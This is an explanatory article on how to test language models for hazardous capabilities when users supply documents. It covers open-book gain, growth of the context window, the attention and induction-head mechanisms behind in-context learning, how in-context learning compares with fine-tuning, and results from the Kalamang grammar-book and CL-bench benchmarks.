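# Testing for Hazardous Capabilities When a Model Learns from Supplied Documents

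## What is being tested when a model is given documents?

A hazardous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could materially help someone cause severe harm, chiefly through biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. Most of the systems tested are large language models. In the simplest form of the test, an evaluator asks the model questions without giving it any reference material, then grades the answers. But users can supply a manual, a stack of papers or a whole textbook along with a question, and the model can use that material even if nothing like it appeared in its training data. A score from a test without documents may therefore be a poor guide to what those users could do.

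### One question, asked twice

A language model processes text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words for its Gemini models. A short word may be a single token, while a long one is split into several. During training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. The weights then stay fixed and determine how the model responds to any input. A model's stored knowledge is whatever it can state or use from its weights when no document is supplied.

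The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. The user's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and usually the answer must all fit within it.

For example, suppose a maker of laboratory instruments releases the Harrow 40, a colorimeter (a bench device that measures the colour of a liquid), with a 320-page manual. The model finished training a year earlier, so its weights contain nothing about the Harrow 40. A technician tells the model that a unit with serial number 1340 shows fault 17 after warming up, and asks how to clear it. Without the manual, the model has only its stored general knowledge of instruments. It will probably suggest restarting the unit, wiping the optics and calling the maker, which is sensible advice for almost any device but does not clear fault 17.

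Now the technician attaches the manual and asks again. A table on page 212 lists fault 17 as a bad reading from the reference tile. Page 88 gives the procedure for re-zeroing the tile with the shutter closed. According to a note on page 301, units with serial numbers below 2000 need the shutter open instead. The model has to combine these three passages to reach the right answer, which is to re-zero the tile with the shutter open. It also has to understand things the manual doesn't explain, such as what zeroing an instrument means, and that understanding comes from the weights.

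In-context learning is when a model does a task using examples or information in its input, with no change to its weights. "Learning" is a slightly loose term for this, because what the model gains from the input doesn't carry over to new conversations. If the technician starts a new conversation the next day without the manual, the model will again suggest a restart.

There are two other ways to use the manual, fine-tuning and retrieval. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it changes the weights. If the maker trained the model on the manual and on sample repairs, the weights would store some of the Harrow 40's peculiarities. Outsiders cannot always fine-tune a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for a model released in September 2026, marks fine-tuning as "not supported". The same page lists web search and file search among the model's tools. Both are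 forms of retrieval, in which a program searches a collection and places only the passages it finds in the context window. Retrieval takes up less of the context window than the whole manual would, but it depends on the search. A search for "fault 17" would find page 212 but might well miss page 301, which does not contain those words.

Putting the entire manual in the context window avoids that risk. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?*, compared the two approaches on six sets of up to 100 test questions each. A specialised pipeline retrieved passages, while general models received the whole collection, about 128,000 tokens, followed by the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.53 with everything in its window and the pipeline averaged 0.52, which is effectively a tie. The pipeline scored higher on the two sets whose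 questions have several correct answers. Many of the questions concern encyclopedic facts that the models may have already stored, so the scores do not cleanly separate reading from recall. Questions about the Harrow 40 avoid this problem because it is invented.

Evaluators use terms from school examinations for the technician's two attempts. In a closed-book test, the model gets the question without reference material, and in an open-book test it also gets relevant documents. The open-book gain is the open-book score minus the closed-book score for the same model on the same questions. A weight-only evaluation is any evaluation that supplies no documents at test time, whether or not someone fine-tuned the model first. It is usually a closed-book test.

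### The most a model can do

A hazardous capability is an ability that could materially help someone cause severe harm. A model's ordinary behaviour can mislead evaluators about whether it has such an ability, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available only to customers Anthropic has approved. An evaluator who tested Fable and counted its refusals as inability would underestimate what Mythos can do.

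Refusal is the most obvious reason a model's typical answer falls short of its best, but models also do worse when the instructions are vague, they have no room to work through the problem, or they get only one try. Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out the best performance the model is capable of. Supplying documents is one way to do this. Others are rewording the question, supplying tools, and choosing among the settings the developer provides. For example, OpenAI offers five levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, from "low" to "max", and a result at "low" is weak evidence of what the model can do at "max".

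Repeated attempts show how far typical and best can diverge. Suppose the model, with the manual, gives the right repair one time in five. Its typical answer is wrong. But the technician can try each suggestion and see whether the fault light goes out, and over ten independent attempts the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Someone with harmful aims can be just as persistent, provided that they too can recognise a success when they see one. (In some fields they cannot, or a failed attempt is expensive, and then the typical answer matters more than this arithmetic suggests.)

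Evaluators therefore want to estimate the most a model can do. Understating a capability is also usually harder to correct than overstating it. If a test overstates a capability, the developer may add unnecessary safeguards or hold back a useful product. These mistakes matter, but the developer can usually reverse them. If the test understates the capability, the developer releases the model with too little protection, and cannot recall the weights if it has published them. Evaluators cannot observe a model's maximum capability directly. A test shows that a model can do at least this well under the conditions tried, but a better-equipped user may get better results.

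### From five pages to several thousand

In 2020, it would have mattered little whether documents belonged among those conditions. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, had a context window of 2,048 tokens. At Google's rate of 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens, and at 300 words to a printed page, that is four or five pages, including the question and the answer. The Harrow 40's manual would come to between 120,000 and 160,000 tokens, about sixty to eighty times GPT-3's window. A technician could have pasted in the fault table, but would have had to know already which other pages mattered.

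By 2024, a model's context window could hold a book. Lee and colleagues give windows of 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 200,000 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 2 million for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro's window was smaller at first. Google's *What is a long context window?* describes a standard window of 128,000 tokens, with 1 million available only to a limited group of developers and business customers. In the same piece, a team member says that processing 10 million tokens at once was already close to the thermal limit of Google's chips.

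The largest windows have not grown steadily since, but windows of a million tokens have become more common. Google Cloud's *Long context* lists 1 million tokens as Gemini's standard window, half of what Lee and colleagues reported for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025 with a window of 200,000 tokens, and its successor, Opus 4.6, on February 5, 2026 with a million. Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists 1 million tokens for all four of the company's current models, including the cheapest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input; the remaining 128,000 equal the longest answer the model can produce. xAI's *grok-4.6* page lists a smaller window of 500,000 tokens.

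At least one company, Subquadratic, has announced a context window of 4 million tokens, in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (December 2, 2026). The company attributes the window's size to a design in which the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas in the standard design it grows with the square of the length. Both the figure and the explanation come from the company.

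| Window, in tokens | English words | Pages of 300 words | A model with that window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,200–1,600 | 4–5 | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 128,000 | 77,000–102,000 | 260–340 | GPT-4o (2024) |
| 200,000 | 120,000–160,000 | 400–530 | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) |
| 500,000 | 300,000–400,000 | 1,000–1,300 | Grok 4.6 (2026) |
| 1,000,000 | 600,000–800,000 | 2,000–2,700 | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) |
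| 4,000,000 | 2.4–3.2 million | 8,000–10,700 | SubQ Savant (2026) |

The page counts are rough estimates that assume plain English prose, and they will differ for dense tables or program code. They measure only how much text fits, and a model may use page 2,000 less well than page 2.

Filling these windows costs little. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so supplying the Harrow 40's manual would cost between $1.20 and $1.60. OpenAI doubles the input rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens, which brings the price of the full 922,000 tokens, roughly 1,800 to 2,500 pages, to about $18, excluding output. Neither the window size nor the price prevents an ordinary user from supplying several technical books.

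### What the closed book leaves open

Suppose an evaluator writes forty questions about the Harrow 40 and puts them to two models. With no manual, each model gets six right, by luck or from general knowledge of instruments. With the manual in the window, the first gets 31 right and the second 14. In symbols, let S(W, D) be the share of the questions that a model with weights W answers correctly when the documents D are in its window, and let ∅ stand for no documents. The open-book gain is

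G = S(W, D) − S(W, ∅),

which comes to 62.5 percentage points for the first model and 20 for the second. Both had the same manual, so the difference between them must come from their weights. And yet the closed-book test, which looked at nothing but the weights, scored the two models as equals. It measured their stored knowledge. The skill of finding, combining and applying what is on the page also resides in the weights, and a test with no pages gives it nothing to work on.

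A model can add to the danger of a hazardous document even when the user already has it, because the user may not be able to use the information without help. The technician had all 320 pages of the manual, for example, but did not know that a note on page 301 reversed an instruction on page 88. Much specialised writing is available to anyone, but few people can use it. The model's contribution varies, however. An expert on the Harrow 40 would gain little from it, and if a document set out every step in plain words, nobody might gain much. Tests should therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the other resources they would have had, including the documents.

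For a given model and set of questions, S(W, ∅) is a single number, while S(W, D) has a separate value for each collection of documents a user might supply, and an evaluator can try only a few of them. A closed-book test establishes how the model performs for a user who supplies no documents. It could establish much more if models that do badly without documents also did badly with them, but the two invented models show that this need not be so, and only experiments on real models can show how often it is.

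## How does a model use knowledge that is not in its weights?

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens, so a line on page 212 of the Harrow 40's manual can affect the vectors of a question typed after it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The manual changes only these temporary vectors, not the weights.

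### Attention over supplied text

The usual formula for attention is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value for that token. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at that token, the key describes what information the token offers, and the value is the information that moves if a query and key match. Q, K and V stack these vectors in rows, one row per token, and Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns exchanged. Each entry of QKᵀ is then the dot product of one query and one key, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. A large dot product means a close match. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, stops the scores from growing with d. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides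 by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V gives a weighted average of the values. In a language model, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

Suppose the manual contains the line "fault 17 tile, fault 23 lamp, fault 31 shutter", and the technician's question ends with "fault 17". Let d be 4, and consider only the words "tile", "lamp" and "shutter". Assume that an earlier layer has added information about the preceding number to each word's vector, so that the keys encode the fault numbers and the values encode the words. The query at the question's "17" is (2, 2, 0, 0).

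| Word in the manual | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tile | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0.936 |
| lamp | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.047 |
| shutter | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.017 |

The weights are e⁴ ≈ 54.6, e¹ ≈ 2.7 and e⁰ = 1, each divided by their sum, 58.3. If the values are (1, 0, 0) for "tile", (0, 1, 0) for "lamp" and (0, 0, 1) for "shutter", attention returns (0.936, 0.047, 0.017). This is almost entirely "tile", and later layers can turn it into a high probability for that word.

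If a corrected manual put "lamp" after "fault 17" and "tile" after "fault 23", the two words would exchange keys and the same calculation would return "lamp". With no manual, the softmax weights would still sum to 1, but they would be spread only over the tokens of the question, none of which contains the answer. Each layer of a real model runs many of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices.

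### Induction heads

The example assumed that "tile" already contained information about "17". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads that would put it there. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, then gives most of its weight to tokens whose predecessor matches the current token, and raises the probability that one of them comes next. So if A was followed by B earlier in the text, the circuit makes B more likely when A appears again. This works whatever A and B are, so the circuit can complete a pair that never occurred in training.

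Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that does two things when given a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it increases that token's probability. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that, early on, induction heads formed just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different point, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of the in-context learning. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and something else that develops at the same time could explain the improvement.

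*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the causal test to somewhat larger models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. Researchers switched off every induction head while the models predicted an artificial sequence of tokens. The two smaller models' predictions fell to chance level. The largest model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off an equal number of other heads made little difference to any of the models. These are still small models, and the task favors the kind of matching that induction heads perform.

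Matching and copying are unlikely to account for the technician's repair. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same heads can complete looser patterns, where the earlier passage only resembles the current one, and this might connect "error 17" with "fault 17". The note on page 301 is harder to explain, because the model has to determine that the note is relevant to the question.

### Learning a formal language from samples

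Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, studied a task that copying alone cannot solve. They randomly generated artificial languages, each from a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states and allows only certain symbols in each one. The same symbol can lead to different continuations depending on the state. For example, one automaton might allow "b" or "c" after an "a" at the start of a string, but only "c" after a later "a". Each problem consisted of 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the model had to predict each next symbol. The test languages did not occur in training, so the model had to learn each one from the strings in the problem.

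Transformers did this better than nine other kinds of network, and no single-layer network did it well. To see how, Akyürek and colleagues examined an eight-layer transformer. Heads in its second and third layers passed information forward from preceding symbols. A head in the fifth layer then attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the latest two symbols. They call this an n-gram head, which is an induction head that matches a longer stretch of text.

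Akyürek and colleagues also compared a larger transformer's predictions with those of simpler methods, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The transformer's distance was 0.21 from a program that counts which symbol tends to follow each pair, 0.31 from an algorithm that tries to reconstruct the automaton, and 0.36 from the true language. Part of the last distance is unavoidable, because the comparison covers only the first 100 symbols of each problem and there is little to learn from at the start. The transformer was clearly closer to counting than to reconstruction, so it had learned the statistics of the strings more than the automaton that produced them. It was trained from scratch on this one task, and today's general models may well do something more elaborate.

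### Inference over familiar tasks

These circuits describe parts of the process. Researchers have also tried to say what kind of learning the whole amounts to, and one proposal, which Xie and colleagues published in 2022, is Bayesian inference. On this account, training exposes the model to many tasks, and the context tells the model which of them it is now facing. If c is the context, y is a possible continuation and τ is a task, then

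P(y | c) = Σ_τ P(y | τ, c) P(τ | c), where P(τ | c) ∝ P(c | τ) P(τ).

The prior P(τ) reflects how common the task τ was in training, and P(c | τ) is how likely the context c would be if τ were the task. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all tasks add up to 1, gives P(τ | c).

A prompt might contain the pairs "sea → mar" and "bread → pan", followed by "dog →". If translation into Spanish and translation into Portuguese are the only candidates and are equally common, the first pair leaves the odds even, because "mar" means "sea" in both languages. The second pair favours Spanish, because the Portuguese for "bread" is "pão". If "pan" has a probability of 0.9 under Spanish and 0.01 under Portuguese, the probability of Spanish rises to 0.9/0.91, or about 99 per cent. The model answers "perro". That word is not in the prompt, so it must come from the weights, and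 the two pairs selected a skill that the model already had.

This explains why Min and colleagues (2022) found that worked examples help even when their labels are random. Chlon and Huang explain in *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) that such examples still show the format, the subject and the range of possible answers, though not which answer is right. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a small model. In training, the model learned facts about a set of subjects, with grammatical cues showing which attribute came next. Researchers then fine-tuned it on some of those subjects to infer the attribute from examples instead, and it could also do this for the rest. Fine-tuning had taught it no new facts, only a new way to retrieve the ones it had.

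The Harrow 40 is harder for this account to explain, because no task in training had "re-zero the reference tile" as its answer to fault 17. The relevant task may be a general one, "answer from the document above", which the model has met many times. But then the prior only helps the model recognise the task. The manual affects the answer through P(y | τ, c), the probability of an answer given the task and the text, and the account does not explain how a model computes that probability. The artificial languages raise a similar difficulty. Every possible automaton can be treated as a hypothesis, including those absent from training, but Akyürek and colleagues point out that no general method is known for computing the resulting sum efficiently, and their transformer's predictions looked more like counting.

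### A resemblance to gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) proposed instead that attention can perform a kind of training on the spot. Developers train models by gradient descent: they calculate how the error would change with each weight, then move the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a tiny model predicts y as wx, starting from w = 0. If the error is ½Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)², one step of size η gives w = ηΣyᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is therefore

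ηΣyᵢ(xᵢx).

Attention without the softmax multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds the results. If the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ and the query is x, this is the same sum as in the gradient descent prediction. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with η = 0.2, gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 6 for x = 3. Attention also gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, without changing any of the transformer's weights.

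The algebra shows that a transformer could learn this way. It also covers cases that the Bayesian account handles awkwardly, because w can take a value that no training task used. The evidence that transformers do learn this way comes mostly from small ones trained on linear regression. Chlon and Huang object that both accounts describe stylised models, one of language and the other of regression.

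A manual is also not a list of inputs with correct outputs. If we recast it as one, with "17" as an input and "tile" as its output, the sum above would behave much like an induction head. This reasonably explains how a model looks up a fault code, but not how it applies the note on page 301.

Chlon and Huang offer a way of adding up what context contributes, whatever the mechanism. They measure the gain in bits, as the improvement in the model's predictions on new questions, and show that on average

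gain = information stored about the question + prior repair − decoding loss.

Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's expectations about what answers look like, and randomly labelled examples can provide only this benefit. The manual adds information about the question itself. Decoding loss is the part of that information that the model has but fails to use. The paper is an ambitious recent preprint, but this equation follows from rearranging probabilities and does not depend on the paper's experiments. For the same reason, the equation cannot explain how a model turns a page of prose into an answer.

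### The same material in the window and in the weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tests whether learning in context leads to much the same generalisations as fine-tuning on the same text, as would be expected if it were just a temporary form of ordinary training. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented information, either by fine-tuning it on training documents or by placing those documents in its context window. They then asked it about things that followed from the documents but were not stated in them.

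One set of 3,600 training examples described fictional celebrities. For some of the celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gave the model a description and scored four possible names. The model was nearly always right when the examples were in its context window, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. It did worse than guessing because it gave higher scores to names that had come after descriptions in training.

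Attention may explain the difference. When the sentence is in the context window, both the name and the description come before the question, so a query that matches one can pick up information about the other. Fine-tuning on text in which the name comes first adjusts the weights to produce the description from the name, but does little to help the model produce the name from the description.

Context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues also wrote 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. From "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", the model should conclude that gruds are rony. Context beat fine-tuning on such deductions and on reversals, but it hardly helped when the documents gave only one fact about a category. A smaller version of the model did better on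 the deductions after fine-tuning than with the documents in its context window. In the celebrity test, the model also used its context window less well when the names were nonsense, so tests with invented material may underestimate what a model can do with realistic text.

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a similar gap in another model family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They invented 75 news items and wrote 375 questions about their consequences. In one item, mathematicians had defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the models had to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with 3 to 32 billion weights did well when the item was in the context window and poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. The two smallest models struggled even with the item in the context window.

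Fine-tuning can do better than this. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out the implications of the documents while they were in its context window, then added these to the training text. Fine-tuning on the expanded text often worked better than supplying the documents in context. Park and colleagues had models write questions and answers about each news item, and training on these brought the larger models close to their in-context scores in mathematics and coding. An evaluator who only fine-tunes a model on a manual and tests it without the manual may therefore underestimate what the model can do with the manual in context, but more careful training could close much of the gap.

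Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reported a contrary result. They taught artificial languages to 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights, using grammars more complex than the automata of Akyürek and colleagues. They scored each model on how reliably it gave correct strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. The score, AUC, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. After fine-tuning on 512 or more strings, every model exceeded 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the context window instead, the averages for the model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78.

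Those figures come from different numbers of examples, but fine-tuning also did better than in-context learning in most models when the numbers were equal. On languages with altered grammars, neither method had an advantage, and both worked only for the language most similar to the one taught. Even with the same grammar, in-context learning did worst when the symbols were tokens that had barely appeared in the model's original training.

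The findings disagree mostly because the models had to learn different things. Lampinen and colleagues asked models for consequences of facts stated in a document, while Ghosh and colleagues asked for a pattern that can't be seen in any single string. Repeated training on many samples suits learning such a pattern. The models also differed, since Ghosh and colleagues tested only fairly small ones that had not been trained to follow instructions.

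### A fact, a procedure and a rule

A manual can supply a fact to look up, such as the meaning of fault 17, or a procedure to follow, such as re-zeroing the tile. It might also contain data from which the reader has to infer a rule. For example, if an appendix lists a unit's errors as 0.4 at 22 degrees, 1.0 at 25 and 2.0 at 30, the technician can work out that the error grows by 0.2 for each degree above 20, even though that rule appears nowhere in the manual.

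A model can correctly use a fact from a supplied document and still fail to carry out the procedure around it. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with an invented software manual for delivery drones. A user asked Gemini 3 Pro for an urgent flight and told it to call a function that did not exist. The model correctly noticed that the function was not in the manual, but the workflow it wrote instead left out the mandatory airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination.

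CL-bench contains 1,899 tasks of this kind, based on 500 documents or collections that experts invented, altered or took from obscure sources. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks, so any higher score is almost all open-book gain. With the documents, ten leading models from 2025 solved 17.2 per cent on average.

| What the model had to learn | GPT-5.1, the best model (%) | Mean of ten models (%) |
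|---|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge of a field | 25.3 | 17.9 |
| A system of rules | 23.7 | 17.3 |
| A procedure | 23.8 | 18.5 |
| Laws inferred from data, or the behaviour of a simulation | 18.1 | 11.7 |

These rates understate the quality of the models' answers, because a model must meet every criterion to solve a task, and a task has 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion nine times in ten, independently of the others, would solve only about 17 per cent of such tasks. A failed answer might be quite useful to someone who could correct a few slips.

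Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring laws from data is harder than applying knowledge already stated, but their finer breakdown shows that the difficulty varied with the kind of data. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent of the tasks based on experimental data, compared with 23.7 per cent of all tasks. Lower scores on observational records and simulations reduced the average for inference tasks. These tasks also had the longest documents on average, which may have made them harder regardless of the inference required.

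A smaller experiment by Lampinen and colleagues isolates the inference better. They invented a mathematical operation resembling differentiation, in which 35ˣ becomes x³⁵ and products follow a special rule, and gave the model worked examples without stating the rules. With few examples, the model did better when it learned from them in context than when it was fine-tuned on them. As the number of examples grew, fine-tuning scores improved steadily while in-context scores hardly changed. Supplying more examples of a rule may therefore help a model less than supplying a document that states the rule.

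## How much can a model learn from a book it has never seen?

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands off western New Guinea. The internet had hardly any Kalamang text when developers trained the first models with long context windows, so the models could not translate it. But the linguist Eline Visser had written a 500-page grammar of Kalamang and a dictionary with more than 3,000 definitions. Researchers could put the grammar in a model's context window and measure how much of the language the model learned.

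### Kalamang from one grammar book

Tanzer and colleagues did this in Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a benchmark they published in 2024. The materials were the grammar, a bilingual word list, and about 400 translated sentences. The models translated 50 sentences in each direction. A person with no knowledge of Kalamang learned it from the same materials and took the same test. On chrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, the person scored 57.0 into Kalamang and 51.6 into English. The best model scores were 45.8 and 44.7.

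Google's Gemini 1.5, announced in 2024, could fit the whole Kalamang grammar in its context window. Google reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

Both results are out of date, since newer models have replaced all the ones involved, and the comparison with a person was never very secure. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* that the test sentences were few, short and easy, and that the person may have learned from them during the test. In Google's study, the person also rated both the model's translations and their own, without being fluent in Kalamang. It is unclear which way that would bias the ratings, but a single learner who also judges the translations is a weak standard for comparison.

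Even a secure match would not show which part of the book the model had used. A grammar explains how a language works and gives hundreds of sentences with translations. A model might do well by reading the explanations, or by copying words and phrases from the sentences.

### Examples and explanations

Aycock and colleagues used the book's formatting to separate its translated examples and word pairs, which make up 18 per cent of the text, from its explanations. They gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested the model on MTOB's two sets of sentences combined.

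They scored the translations with chrF++, which breaks the model's translation and the reference translation into short pieces and counts the pieces they share. If P is the share of the model's pieces that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's pieces that also occur in the model's translation, then

F = 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives more weight to R. Suppose the reference is "tile", the model writes "tiles", and the pieces are pairs of adjacent letters. The reference has three pairs (ti, il, le) and the model's word has the same three plus "es". So P is 3/4, R is 1 and F is 3.75/4, or about 0.94. The full metric does this for runs of one to six characters and of one or two words, averages the results and multiplies by 100. A score of 34 therefore does not mean that 34 per cent of the sentences were right. A translation with the right words and the wrong endings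 can score well, and even an untaught model scores above zero because some letters match by chance. MTOB's chrF leaves out the word pieces, so its scores are not comparable with these.

| What Gemini 1.5 Flash had in its window | Length (words and punctuation marks) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole grammar | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The grammar's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
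| The grammar's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| A few examples retrieved for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| The grammar, the word list and 400 more translated sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Giving the model the whole grammar book raised its score for translation into Kalamang by 23.4 points. The book's examples alone raised it by 19.8 points, and for translation into English they did slightly better than the whole book. When Aycock and colleagues laid the examples out more neatly, each with a gloss (a word-by-word key to meaning and grammar), the score into Kalamang rose to 33.7, 0.7 below the score with the whole book. Into English, the same layout scored 32.8, a little worse than the plain extract of examples.

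Retrieval worked even better when translating into Kalamang. For each word in the source sentence, a program picked out five examples from the book with similar spelling. This prompt was less than a hundredth the length of the grammar, yet the model scored 4.5 points higher with it than with the grammar. The model evidently needed mostly a small set of relevant sentences, and the rest of the book may have made them harder to find.

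Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that language models make effective use of grammatical explanations for translation. They support this with a regression across all their prompts. If x is the percentage of the test's distinct words that appear in the prompt, the score for translation into Kalamang is roughly 14.4 + 0.37x. Every prompt fell close to this line, including those with explanations, so the explanations seem to have helped only to the extent that they contained useful words. However, the regression rests on fewer than twenty prompts, and those with the most vocabulary also tended to have the most examples, so the effects of vocabulary and examples are hard to separate.

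The model scored 22.6 with the explanations alone, double its score with nothing in the window, but it could have done so without learning any grammar from the rules. The explanations quote Kalamang words, and the model scored 29.1 with the word list, which contains no grammar. On the fitted line, a prompt containing about 22 per cent of the test's words would score 22.6.

The 22.6 also does not prove that the model was unable to follow a rule. Visser wrote the explanations to accompany examples that this version had removed. A rule about where the object goes does little for a reader who does not know the word for the object, and a person given the same 81,300 words would struggle too. The metric also gives more credit for finding the right words than for putting them in the right order, so it would reflect only part of any benefit from grammar. The glosses contain grammar too, such as a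 label marking a word as the object, so the finding is about explanations in prose rather than grammar in general.

Tests in two other languages strengthen the conclusion because each used 1,012 sentences. Gemini already had some knowledge of Nepali and of Guarani, a language of Paraguay. A Nepali grammar made almost no difference to its translations. A Guarani grammar lowered its score for translating into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2, an open-book gain of minus 4.4 points, and the grammar's explanations alone lowered it to 19.3. A relevant book can evidently make a model perform worse when the model already has some knowledge and the book is not in a form it can use.

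Aycock and colleagues also tried tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In one, the model had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from the same words in random order. It was right 76 per cent of the time with the whole book, 80 per cent with the examples, and 83 per cent with the examples plus a list of the language's grammatical features from a linguistic database, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They take the last result as a sign that models can use grammar if it comes in a suitable form. The evidence is weak, because the 3-point gain over the examples alone is about three sentences in a test of this size.

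Finally, they fine-tuned NLLB, a small translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's translated sentences. After an hour of training on one graphics processor, it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang. This matched Gemini given the whole grammar, though NLLB did worse when translating into English. Gemini fine-tuned on the same sentences scored 6 to 12 points lower than both NLLB and an unmodified Gemini with the sentences in its context window.

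### Finding a rule and applying it

A model that gains nothing from a chapter of rules may have failed to find the right rule, or found it and failed to apply it. A test with the whole book in the context window doesn't show which step failed. Zhang and colleagues studied the two steps separately in a paper for the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They worked with Zhuang, a language of southern China, and matched individual grammar rules with sentences that required them.

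The model's main obstacle was finding the relevant rule. When the researchers supplied it, the model could apply simple rules but had trouble with complicated ones. It got better at both finding and applying rules when the researchers rewrote them as short computer programs. For example, "put the adjective after the noun, unless it is a number" becomes a function that checks for a number and returns the words in the right order. The function states the condition and the exception explicitly, whereas a grammarian might spread them over a paragraph, and models have seen a great deal of code in training.

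This qualifies what Aycock and colleagues found but doesn't overturn it. Prose rules scattered through 81,300 words did little for translation, but single rules in an explicit form helped. However, the Zhuang researchers had already split the grammar into separate rules. An ordinary user who pastes in a book hasn't done this, but could ask a model to do it first.

### Five hundred unfamiliar contexts

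Kalamang is one language, and vocabulary matters more in translation than in most tasks. CL-bench, the benchmark with the invented drone manual, covers a much wider range of material. Dou and colleagues based its tasks on 500 documents, which they call contexts, including product manuals, research papers, legal codes, transcripts and tables of measurements. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks, or about 10,000 hours in total. About half the tasks come in sequences where later tasks build on the solutions to earlier ones.

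The contexts in CL-bench are shorter than the Kalamang grammar. The input averages 10,400 tokens and never exceeds 65,000. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026), which ran the benchmark on four open models, reports a median context length of 20,000 characters, perhaps a dozen printed pages. CL-bench therefore tests learning from something closer to a report or a short manual than a book.

The experts used three methods to keep the models from answering from stored knowledge. Some invented material, such as the laws and court precedents of an imaginary country or a new programming language. Others altered real historical events, scientific definitions or technical specifications. The rest collected real material that was obscure or very recent, such as research from a narrow field or the manual of a newly released product.

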